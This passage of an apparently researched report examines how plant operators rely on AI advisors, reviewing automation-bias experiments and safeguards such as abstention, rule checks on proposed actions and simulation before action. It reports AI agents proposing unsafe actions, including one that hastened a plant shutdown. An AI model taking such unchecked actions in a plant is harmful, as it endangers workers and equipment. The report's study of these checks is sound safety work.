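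A second experiment, He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), found the same pattern among 372 people. Participants clicked more than in the first experiment, possibly because they had to cite at least four sources in their essays. But in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes, the average participant spent only 23 to 69 seconds in total reading opened sources, depending on the layout. Dividing the total reading time by the number of visits gives 15 to 20 seconds per visit. An operator could read a highlighted paragraph in that time but would struggle to find the right one in a manual.

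It is therefore sensible for a plant to show on the screen itself anything that an operator must see. The unit and revision should appear beside the answer, because many people will never open the page that has them in its header.

### Citations raise trust even when nobody reads them

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but that five citations earned no more trust than one. For some participants, they replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Their abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Readers had to move the pointer over a citation's number to see whether it was relevant. When they had checked a random citation this way, the answer scored an average of 7.55 out of 10, compared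 with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw AI-written search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share an answer, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have caught.

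A plant's software can block invented sources, but a real page about the wrong pump would look as credible as the right one. If operators react as the public did, a citation could lead them to trust the answer before anyone has read the page.

### When the answer is wrong

A display should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 online workers into five groups of 16, gave each group a different kind of help, and asked them to judge whether claims written to be difficult were true or false. GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

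| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it were correct only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or overlook what it omits, despite other available evidence. Adding the passages to the explanation seemed to raise accuracy slightly, to 43%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

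Explanations did save time. People took about 1 minute per claim with an explanation, 2.5 minutes with the passages and 2.7 minutes with both. The ten passages came to nearly 1,900 words, which would take almost eight minutes to read in full, so most people must have skimmed them.

Whether it pays to show both sides depends on how often the advisor is right. If *a* is the advisor's accuracy, *R* is the share of correct decisions people make when it is right and *W* is their share when it is wrong, then

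overall share of correct decisions = *aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*

Based on the figures from Si and colleagues, showing arguments for both sides leads to better decisions only if the advisor is right less than 60% of the time. Suppose the advisor is right on 950 of 1,000 questions and people react as they did in the experiment. Showing both sides would then prevent about 10 bad decisions on the 50 wrong answers but add about 133 on the right ones. An advisor should therefore show competing diagnoses when the evidence is really divided, rather than invent a case for the other side every time.

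Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately and together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults yes-or-no questions that most people can't answer from memory, along with prepared answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. When the AI was wrong, 22% of people answered correctly if they saw only its answer. Adding an explanation lowered that figure to 17%, adding sources raised it to 32%, and adding both resulted in 23%. When the AI was right, people did best with both (80% correct) and somewhat worse with sources alone (73%).

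Sources helped in this experiment even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source got the question right, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. Most people who opened a source therefore still answered incorrectly. They also took about twice as long (2.1 minutes against 1.1, across right and wrong AI answers). Because they chose to click, they may already have been more careful than the others. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, whereas a page from the wrong unit's procedure would confirm the AI's error.

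Visible contradictions were a better warning. People got 30% of the questions right when a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 17% when its explanation was consistent. One answer, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong answers contained a contradiction, so those questions may have been easier. But in the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason workers gave for correctly rejecting an explanation. Answers from current models probably contain fewer contradictions, which would leave readers with fewer clues when an answer is wrong.

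The 2026 experiments confirm that people seldom open sources, but none used a current model to repeat the comparison by Si and colleagues, so the size of the effect a wrong explanation would have today is hard to estimate.

### Marking doubt and committing first

Some tools colour text according to the software's confidence in it. Li and Aral found that this lowered trust whether the tool marked only doubtful passages or also marked confident ones in green. People apparently took any colouring as a warning, so it would do little to direct their attention to one wrong valve number.

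Telling people what to inspect seems to work better. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, gives a reason to doubt each one and suggests what to do next. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, this display made checking more efficient and lowered perceived workload compared with plain confidence marks. The test was small, but its limit on checking makes it closer to an operator's situation than most of the other experiments.

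Before building the display, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in AI-written texts. Readers who knew little about a subject tended to doubt the whole text without being able to name a particular problem, while those with some knowledge noticed conflicts with what they knew. Operators know what a normal pressure or valve line-up looks like, so they should find a specific warning easier to use.

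Another method makes people commit to their own answer before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this alongside a forced wait and advice given only on request. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people disliked the designs that worked best. The participants were making decisions about meal ingredients, and none of the later experiments on cited answers described here included a group that had to answer first. A plant could easily try this by having the operator tap a suspected cause before the advisor's ranking appears. This would make sense for a pump seal that deteriorates over an hour, but in a fast event even a short delay might do more harm than good.

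### Do these results apply to operators?

The exact percentages almost certainly don't carry over to plant operations. Kim and colleagues chose questions that people couldn't answer unaided, whereas operators know their plant and can compare an answer with their instruments. Operators also work in a crew, and people seem to check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher and clicked on sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. But a crew facing a trip may check less because time is short, whereas Si and colleagues set no time limit.

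Most research with nuclear staff has not tested whether evidence helps them catch errors. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes VIPER, an Idaho National Laboratory tool that diagnoses faults in a plant's circulating water pumps and shades its AI-written text by confidence. The team asked utility staff what information they would need to trust the tool's recommendations, and interviewed specialists about its usability. Such preferences are useful to designers but can mislead them about safety. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated the justification for a wrong answer more highly with an explanation and sources than with sources alone, but they caught fewer errors.

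Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and called for controlled experiments on how retrieval-augmented generation affects operators. They report that high risk can make people check more carefully in some settings and rely more on automation in others. Their team was already testing colour-coded confidence with eye tracking and comparing students with laboratory employees. That comparison should help show how well results from students generalize, although laboratory employees are not licensed operators either. Studies of operators in simulators are closer to the control room, but most involve other kinds of advice.

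### The Ulsan interface

A plant display can show more than documents. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a screen designed at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea. AI models diagnose the plant's state from live data, and the screen shows the diagnosis with evidence for and against it. The operator remains responsible for choosing the procedure.

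When the software detects an abnormal condition, a button lights up on the operator's normal display. Pressing it opens a screen with a yellow panel that names the most likely plant state and gives the number of the matching abnormal operating procedure. Another panel shows the time left before a trip, with a colour for the level of risk. A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, and those that contributed less in orange and then yellow. A true-or-false table lists the procedure's entry conditions, which must hold before the crew starts it. If a sensor seems faulty, a grey entry appears there too.

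Operators click to see further detail. Selecting the diagnosis shows the other candidates with a confidence level for each, and selecting the time to trip lists the measurements that could cause a trip. A shared panel shows current values, setpoints and trends for whatever the operator selects, so the operator can check a claim without leaving the screen. A separate button opens the procedure.

Cho and Lee present a screen design that they plan to connect to a plant simulator and test with operators. The gains they expect in speed and accuracy are reasonable but untested. They acknowledge that the diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in events they were not trained on, react badly to faulty instruments, and lose accuracy when simulator data differ from real plant data.

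The experiments on clicking suggest two changes. First, when two diagnoses are close, both should be visible from the start. Cho and Lee want operators to compare several diagnoses, but the alternatives stay hidden until somebody selects the first one. Second, the screen should show sensor checks even when there is no fault, with a short line such as "4 of 4 pressure sensors agree". It now shows them only when there is a fault, so a blank space could mean either that the sensors are healthy or that the check isn't running. Operators at Three Mile Island misread a panel light in much the same way.

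### What a live reading can test

Even when a quotation shows that a document supports a statement, operators may need a live reading to tell whether the statement applies to the plant now. Suppose an advisor blames falling pressure on a leak and quotes a manual: "A leak in the cooling circuit lowers pressure." The quotation is accurate, but the manual would contain that sentence even if the plant had a broken sensor and no leak.

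Probability makes the difference clear. For a sensor fault and a leak,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if sensor fault) / P(evidence if leak)

Suppose the advisor estimates an 80% chance of a leak and a 20% chance of a sensor fault, so the odds of a sensor fault are 1 to 4. The operator then notices that one pressure sensor disagrees with the other three. If this happens in 90% of sensor faults and 3% of leaks, it multiplies the odds by 30. They become 30 to 4, or about an 88% chance of a sensor fault. The quotation from the manual doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely in both cases.

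A reading that fits every likely cause is just as uninformative. Low pressure is an example here, so a table that marks "pressure low" as true for the leak procedure does little to support the leak diagnosis. The display should prioritize readings that differ between the likely causes, such as pressurizer level or the agreement between sensors.

Readings can mislead too, especially if the advisor made its diagnosis from the same broken sensor, so the check needs a separate instrument. It may also need a record of staff actions, because someone may have changed the plant on purpose. VIPER shows operation logs alongside its trends so that users can tell a pump that staff have switched off from one that is deteriorating.

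Once the readings support a diagnosis, the operator still needs the exact wording of the current procedure, and a quotation or page image is the right way to check it.

### A screen for an operator with two minutes

Take the failed sensor from the first section. The real pressure is now 150 atmospheres and falling by 10 a minute, and the reactor trips at 130. The simplest estimate of the time left is

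(150 − 130) / 10 = 2 minutes

The crew would take its memorised first actions without waiting for the advisor. The screen should confirm that the crew is treating the right fault, or warn it quickly if not. This invented example shows what the screen could show first and what it could show later.

| Operator's question | Shown at once | Waits for a click |
|---|---|---|
| How long do we have? | Trip in about 2 minutes at present rate | Pressure trend and trip setpoint |
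| What is the likely cause? | Sensor 1 failed high: reads 165 atm, other three read 150 | Trend for each sensor and confidence figures |
| Could it be a leak? | Unlikely: pressurizer level steady | Make-up flow, humidity and radiation |
| Which procedure applies? | Unit 2 sensor-failure procedure, current revision; both entry conditions met | Page image with the conditions highlighted |
| What should we confirm? | Spray valve position: no data, check the panel | Other missing readings |

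The "shown at once" column has about 40 words and takes about 10 seconds to read, which leaves the operator time to compare the pressure sensors on the main panel and look at the spray valves. By comparison, people in the experiment by Si and colleagues needed a full minute with an explanation and more than the whole two minutes with the passages.

The second row gives the reason for the diagnosis, a pair of readings the operator can verify. The third gives the most dangerous alternative and the evidence against it. Humidity and radiation can come later, because normal values this early would be weak reassurance. The confidence figure can also come later, since "80%" wouldn't tell the operator which instrument to look at.

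Long explanations, reports of similar events and the chat box should also be hidden at first, though an engineer may want them an hour later. One click should open the page image at the entry conditions, with the unit and revision still visible in the header.

The screen also has to handle weak or missing evidence. If the level were falling as well, the software should give the leak the same size and position as the sensor fault, and name the next reading that would distinguish between them. If it couldn't find a current Unit 2 procedure, the fourth row should read "No current procedure found", and the software should not offer the Unit 1 version instead.

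## What do control-room operators do with imperfect advice?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, operators act on wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to act on a problem because the advice didn't mention it. In the earlier example of the failed pressurizer sensor, the crew makes an error of commission if the advisor wrongly diagnoses a leak and they start the leak procedure even though the sensors disagree. They make an error of omission if the advisor correctly identifies the failed sensor but doesn't mention that a spray valve has also jammed open, and nobody checks the valve.

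Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, writes that omission errors occur when people take an automated system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Terminology varies between papers, and Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice.

### Why a good advisor's mistakes are harder to catch

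Checking takes time, and with a reliable advisor it nearly always confirms the advice. Operators therefore learn to check less, which Stein calls learned carelessness. If an advisor is right with probability *r* each time, and its errors are independent, the chance that an operator sees no error in *n* consultations is

P(no error seen) = *r*ⁿ

If an advisor is right 95% of the time, only about 8% of operators would consult it 50 times without getting a wrong answer. At 99%, about 60% would, and they would have no experience of what a wrong answer looks like. The more reliable advisor is still safer as long as its errors fall faster than the operators' checking does, but the gain is smaller than the increase from 95% to 99% suggests.

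*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not properly checked it against the other readings. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to do this.

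In their own first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students run a similar simulation. The students had to keep the air in a space capsule breathable despite faults such as leaking valves and broken sensors, and record the carbon dioxide level every minute. One group worked without an aid. The other groups had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, one that also listed the actions to take, or one that carried out the actions once the student approved. To verify most diagnoses, students had to click on two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds.

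The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but they also produced automation bias, and the aid that gave only a diagnosis was no less likely to do so than the others. Students who had used the most automated aid had more trouble taking over by hand when it failed. So plant managers can't assume that operators will think for themselves just because an advisor gives only a diagnosis.

In a second experiment, seeing the aid fail changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. This is a good reason to include deliberate errors by the aid in operator training. Stein reports that in aviation, practice with deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, but does not eliminate it.

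The second experiment also suggested three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't look at the readings that contradict it, some open the right reading but don't take in what it shows, and some see the contradiction and dismiss it. A display that puts evidence beside the advice should help the first group, but it may do little for the other two.

Professionals are less prone to these errors than novices but still make them. Stein describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not do so. In a US trial with clinicians, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Working in a crew may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed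 to flag.

### The formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, from Turin and Dublin, tested an AI aid on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The participants were 47 graduate chemical engineering students, and about half had the aid. (The listed group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.) Both groups had on-screen procedures and faced three faults: a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling failure that set off many alarms.

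The aid combined a probability model of the plant with software that had learned by trial and error to choose control settings. It was not a language model. It identified the fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and showed a shortened procedure suited to the plant's current state.

Students with the aid acted faster, set the controls more accurately and reported lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that students with the aid looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. According to the abstract, their awareness of the situation increased, but the detailed results show lower awareness scores. Abbas and colleagues warn of over-reliance.

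The evidence on workload and awareness is weaker than this summary suggests. On the workload questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower with the aid. Awareness was significantly lower with the aid when measured by observers' questions during the run, but not when measured by a questionnaire afterwards.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the observers also asked the two groups different questions. They asked students without the aid which alarm to verify first, but asked students with it what the aid's suggestion was about. The first question came as early as the second minute for students with the aid, compared with about the sixth minute for many others. The questions and their timing may account for some of the difference in awareness.

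Abbas and colleagues never deliberately made the aid give wrong advice. They treated its suggestions as optimal and measured how far each student departed from them. Following the aid was therefore a sensible strategy, and the experiment can't show how often students would have followed bad advice.

### Alarms, procedures and advice compared

The 47 students appear to be half of a larger experiment with 92 participants, mostly master's students and a few university staff. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analyses 87 of them in four groups. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI aid as well. The table compares each group with the one before it.

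| What changed | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms sorted by priority | Fewer alarms in one fault | Fewer errors |
| Procedures on screen, not paper | Faster response in one fault | No significant change in errors |
| AI aid added | Faster reaction and recovery in both, but no change in errors | No significant change in speed or errors |

Sorting the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced the error rate, and it did so in the hardest scenario. Even this could be due to chance, because the researchers compared about 30 measures for each pair of groups, and one or two would normally look significant by luck. The result is still a reason for a plant to fix its alarm system before buying an advisor.

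The aid saved a lot of time on the simpler faults. In the first fault, students with the aid switched the failed controller to manual in an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for students who had only on-screen procedures. Part of this gain probably came from the aid's early warning, since students without the aid had to wait for an alarm. An assistant that only searches documents could not provide that warning.

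Amazu and colleagues also found that several participants didn't notice the aid's suggestions at first, and that some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the aid only when they were running out of time. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the aid. Its shortened procedures left out steps from the full ones, so a difference between them didn't mean that either was wrong.

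Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions until the operator asks for them. This would encourage operators to diagnose the problem themselves first, but it would also delay the early warning that probably saved students so much time. One compromise would be to tell operators immediately that something is wrong but hold back the suggested cause.

Tools other than AI may also lower awareness. In a comparison of paper and on-screen procedures with 46 participants, described in *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, those who used paper had slightly better awareness. Searching a binder takes longer, but it may make people think about which procedure they need.

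### Two trials of nuclear diagnosis

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested an aid for choosing the right abnormal operating procedure. According to Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators took part after training and a qualification test. The aid cut both errors and decision time by 25%, raised decision accuracy by 18% and reduced mental workload. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* reports a similar benefit from software that quickly suggested likely procedures.

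These results support the idea of an advisor that helps a crew choose its procedure. They show little about how a crew would respond to a bad suggestion, because the summary mentions no deliberately wrong advice. Students also have more to gain from a correct suggestion than experienced operators, who may recognise the event without help.

In the spring of 1991, the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway, had nuclear operators diagnose faults on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor (Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden, 1992, *Effects on operators´ problem solving behaviour*). Operators made better diagnoses with DISKET, a Japanese expert system that worked from rules written in advance. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* adds that operators with DISKET searched more directly and narrowly than those without it.

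A narrow search saves time if the aid identifies the right fault, but if it identifies the wrong one, the crew is less likely to notice the reading that reveals the mistake. The published abstracts mention no deliberately wrong diagnoses, so the trial supports the benefit of a narrower search but does not measure this risk.

### The 70% finding

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids in 2007 and found that people performed better as the aids became more reliable. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below roughly 70%. Reliability affected performance more under high workload, presumably because busy people depend more on an aid.

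*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that people may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability drops below about 75% and they would do better without it. How obvious the aid's errors are also affects how much people depend on it.

The threshold can't be the same for every task, because it depends on how well people do alone. Let *R* and *W* again be their shares of correct decisions when the aid is right and when it is wrong, and *H* their share without it. The aid breaks even at a reliability of

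*a* = (*H* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

Suppose a crew is right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. The aid must then be correct (80 − 40) / (95 − 40), or about 73%, of the time for the crew to do as well with it as without it. For a more skilled crew with figures of 90%, 97% and 50%, the aid must be correct about 85% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an aid that helps students could make experienced operators perform worse.

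The 70% figure describes how people perform with an aid and is not a safety target. For the less skilled crew in the example, an advisor that was right 75% of the time would raise the share of correct decisions from 80% to only 81%. The crew would make a wrong decision after wrong advice in 15 of every 100 events. The calculation also counts a wrong decision that wastes ten minutes the same as one that damages a reactor.

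Another objection is that even a highly reliable aid may bring little benefit, because people sometimes underuse it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a signal was present. The aid had a sensitivity, or *d*′, of 3, which corresponds to about 93% correct answers if it has no bias towards yes or no. People with the aid still performed poorly, and they combined its judgments with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

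Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that automation failures were most likely to do harm once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the space capsule study, however, automation bias was about as strong when the automation gave only a diagnosis. This distinction is less clear for a plant advisor, because naming a fault often determines which procedure the crew will follow.

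### Trust and skill in operating crews

An operator who trusts automation too much may also misjudge how an event is going. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, another Halden study, compared nuclear operators' trust in automation with how accurately they judged their own performance in a simulator. In scenarios that required them to reason from their knowledge of the plant, operators with high trust overrated their performance, those with low trust underrated it, and those with intermediate trust judged it realistically. This relationship did not appear in scenarios where operators could follow rules.

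The researchers suggest that trust affects how people assess themselves, although overconfident people may simply be more trusting. Either way, diagnosing an unfamiliar fault usually requires more reasoning than carrying out a procedure. An operator who trusts the advisor too much may therefore be slow to notice the crew's mistakes during diagnosis, when the advice has the most influence.

Loss of skill is harder to study because it may take months or years. Stein warns that people lose skills they no longer practise, including the ones they need to detect an AI system's errors. The students in the space-capsule experiment had trouble returning to manual control, but they were new to the task, so they had no long-established skills to lose. The formaldehyde sessions lasted two hours, half of which was training. A plant that introduces an advisor would need to keep testing how well its operators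 work without it.

### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested licensed operators using a language-model advisor that was sometimes wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of students, older kinds of software, or aids that gave only good advice. A utility could run such a trial in its own training simulator.

Licensed crews would face the same set of abnormal events, half of them with an advisor and half with only their usual displays and procedures. The trial would tell everyone that the advisor can make mistakes, as a plant would have to do anyway. Most of its advice would be correct, but the researchers would plant a few errors of the kinds that real assistants make:

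- a wrong diagnosis with a genuine quotation from the manual
- a limit taken from the sister unit's procedure
- a correct diagnosis that leaves out a second fault, such as a jammed valve

In a few events, the advisor would decline to answer, so that the researchers could see whether crews lose time waiting for it. They would record which procedure each crew chose, how long the crew took, and whether it followed wrong advice or rejected good advice. Eye tracking would show whether anyone looked at the contradicting instrument before acting. Observers would ask both groups the same awareness questions at the same moments, unlike in the formaldehyde experiment. A final event without the advisor would test whether crews could still manage alone.

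The first planted error would be the most informative, because afterward crews know from experience that the advisor can fail and may check it more carefully. It would also be the hardest to study, because each crew can encounter it only once. If 6 of 20 crews followed the first wrong recommendation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so several utilities would have to pool their results to get a useful estimate.

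The trial should run over many months of regular training so that crews get used to good advice before the first planted error. If that error came in the first hour, crews would still be wary of the new tool. Instructors would have to correct each planted error after the session so that nobody took a false limit back to the control room.

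## Can checks around the advisor stop a wrong answer from doing harm?

Operators sometimes follow wrong advice even when another instrument contradicts it, so a plant may want to stop such advice before it reaches them. Checking the answer against its cited page won't always catch the error, because the page can support a step that is wrong for the event. The advisor can also be set to decline to answer when its confidence is low, or to recommend only approved procedures. Software can simulate an action before anyone takes it, or a separate diagnostic engine can identify the fault so that the language model only has to explain it.

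In the earlier example of the failed pressurizer sensor, the advisor might wrongly diagnose a leak and recommend the leak procedure. A safeguard will stop this advice only if it uses information that the advisor lacked or did not use.

### Declining to answer when unsure

Abstention requires some measure of how unsure the model is. The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence, but the answer is often too high. Software can also read the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. A low probability for "95" in "95 °C" suggests that the number is a guess. These probabilities can mislead too, because the model may split probability among several wordings of the same answer.

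Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and group the answers by meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, a common measure of disagreement is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If all five answers give a leak as the cause, *H* is 0. If three give a leak and two give a sensor, *H* is about 0.97. The plant tests the advisor on questions with known answers and picks a cut-off for *H* above which the advisor must decline to answer.

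In an invented example, an advisor gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Of its 100 wrong answers, 60 are guesses that change from one attempt to the next, and 40 come from a wrong page that the search returns every time. If the cut-off removed 50 of the guesses, 2 of the wrong-page answers and 90 correct answers, the advisor would answer 858 questions and get 48 wrong, lowering its error rate from 10% to 5.6%. But 38 of those 48 errors would be wrong-page answers, which operators find hardest to catch.

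The false leak diagnosis could get through in the same way. If the model reads the same misleading data on every attempt, it will probably diagnose a leak all five times. A cut-off chosen by testing routine questions may also work poorly in an abnormal event, when the questions are different.

An advisor that declines to answer should still offer something useful. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the advisor lacks authority. In the pressurizer event, "compare the four pressure sensors" would help the crew more than "I don't know". The framework also judges the diagnosis and the action separately, so advice with an incomplete diagnosis can pass if it recommends a sensible check, and advice that skips a mandatory step fails even if the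 diagnosis is correct.

### Recommending only approved procedures

A plant can limit the model to actions that engineers have approved, with a permitted range for each setting, and then check every proposal against fixed rules. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, used rules based on the plant's piping and instrumentation drawings. They check whether the equipment exists, whether someone can operate it, and what the action would affect downstream, and they compare the proposal with a list of forbidden actions. Language models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of test runs, and the rules caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they covered. Other kinds could still get through, because engineers have to foresee an error before they can write a rule against it.

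The rules in ADMITBench also check whether the readings behind a proposal are valid, whether the advisor has the authority to make it, and whether the required steps come first. They reject a proposal that fails any one check, however well it does on the others. A model in a purely advisory role may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but it may not give a direct instruction to operate equipment.

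The leak procedure is approved, so limiting the advisor to a list of approved procedures would not by itself stop the false diagnosis. Comparing the procedure's entry conditions with live readings would help only if one of those conditions, such as a falling pressurizer level, distinguishes a leak from a failed sensor.

### Simulating an action before anyone takes it

A permitted action can make an event worse. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant in which a drum was losing liquid through a leak. An AI agent lowered the drum's target level, which its rules allowed, so the controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes without the agent.

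Simulation can catch this kind of mistake. The software copies the plant's current state into a model of the plant, runs the model forward with and without the proposed action, and compares the results. It rejects the action if the model predicts a shutdown or a large loss of safety margin. In the drum example, an agent with this check cut the feed rate and raised a temperature target instead, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

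The prediction depends on what the simulator assumes about the fault. If it assumes a leak, it will probably show that adding water helps, and the false diagnosis will pass the check. A better design would simulate the procedure under each plausible cause. In the simulation with a failed sensor and open spray valves, the pressure would keep falling. Even this design would miss a fault that nobody has modelled, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action* (2026).

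In their experiments, language-model agents proposed responses to faults in two small simulated plants, and software returned each rejected proposal with the reasons. When a reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in all ten runs, typically after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten, each time on its first proposal, and failed in the other six despite corrections. A second attempt helps when a model has made a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the fault tends to repeat its mistake. Both models are small and old, but this probably applies to newer ones too.

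### PRO-AID: a diagnosis from physics

PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory, makes the diagnosis itself rather than leaving it to the language model. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) explains that the tool uses equations that link the readings of a healthy plant. The difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, should stay near zero.

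Consider a heat exchanger in which the same liquid flows at the same rate on both sides. The hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms, so

*r* = (*T*hot in − *T*hot out) − (*T*cold out − *T*cold in)

In a made-up example, the hot side cools from 300 °C to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 °C to 250 °C, so *r* is 0. If the hot outlet sensor reads 10 °C too high, *r* becomes (300 − 210) − (250 − 150) = −10.

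This residual alone shows only that something is wrong with the exchanger or one of its sensors. PRO-AID therefore compares many residuals. A fault moves the residuals that depend on the faulty part away from zero and leaves the others near zero, and this pattern can point to a single cause.

Dave and colleagues tried this on a loop that purifies liquid sodium at Argonne. Staff added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, and PRO-AID identified the sensor as faulty. A program called a symbolic engine selected the plant data and results that GPT-4 received. GPT-4 then listed the readings behind the diagnosis and explained why the other faults didn't fit.

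According to Argonne National Laboratory, this engine ensures that the model's explanations rest only on the data and the physical models. The evidence for that is thin, since the experiment covered one sensor fault and produced no error rate. In one odd explanation, GPT-4 described a healthy sensor's readings as becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was correct, but an operator might well have doubted it.

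Of the four safeguards, an engine like PRO-AID seems the most likely to catch the false leak diagnosis, because it could compare the four pressure sensors directly. It would work less well in a plant with few sensors. PRO-AID can calculate some missing readings from others, but those calculations also need working sensors. Two simultaneous faults might produce a pattern that matches neither fault. The language model can still misreport a correct diagnosis, so the screen should show the engine's result beside the model's explanation.

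### The SABIC study

The fullest test of a language model in abnormal events comes from SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, in August 2026. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a model that managed a simulated chemical plant by changing settings itself instead of advising a person. The study therefore tests the model's decisions and the checks around them, but doesn't show how an operator would use the same advice.

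The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation with a reactor, a separator and a stripping column. The software consulted the model when a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. The model received a summary of trends, alarms and margins to the safety limits, and it could test actions on a simulator. It then picked one of twelve diagnoses and one action. It could change any of nine targets within set ranges, switch on either of two protective control functions, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. Software checked every proposal against fixed limits, and also ran a six-hour simulation to check changes to targets or control functions. Accepted actions took effect after a three-minute delay.

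Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with different measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of up to 48 hours. Five scenarios needed no response, five were dangerous because the plant tripped every time under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that basic control couldn't make. Any trip or deliberate shutdown counted as a failure.

| What managed the plant | Episodes within limits | Trips | Correct fault named at least once | Model cost per episode |
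|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 24 of 39 | 15 | – | – |
| Advanced control designed by engineers | 39 of 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 39 of 39 | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
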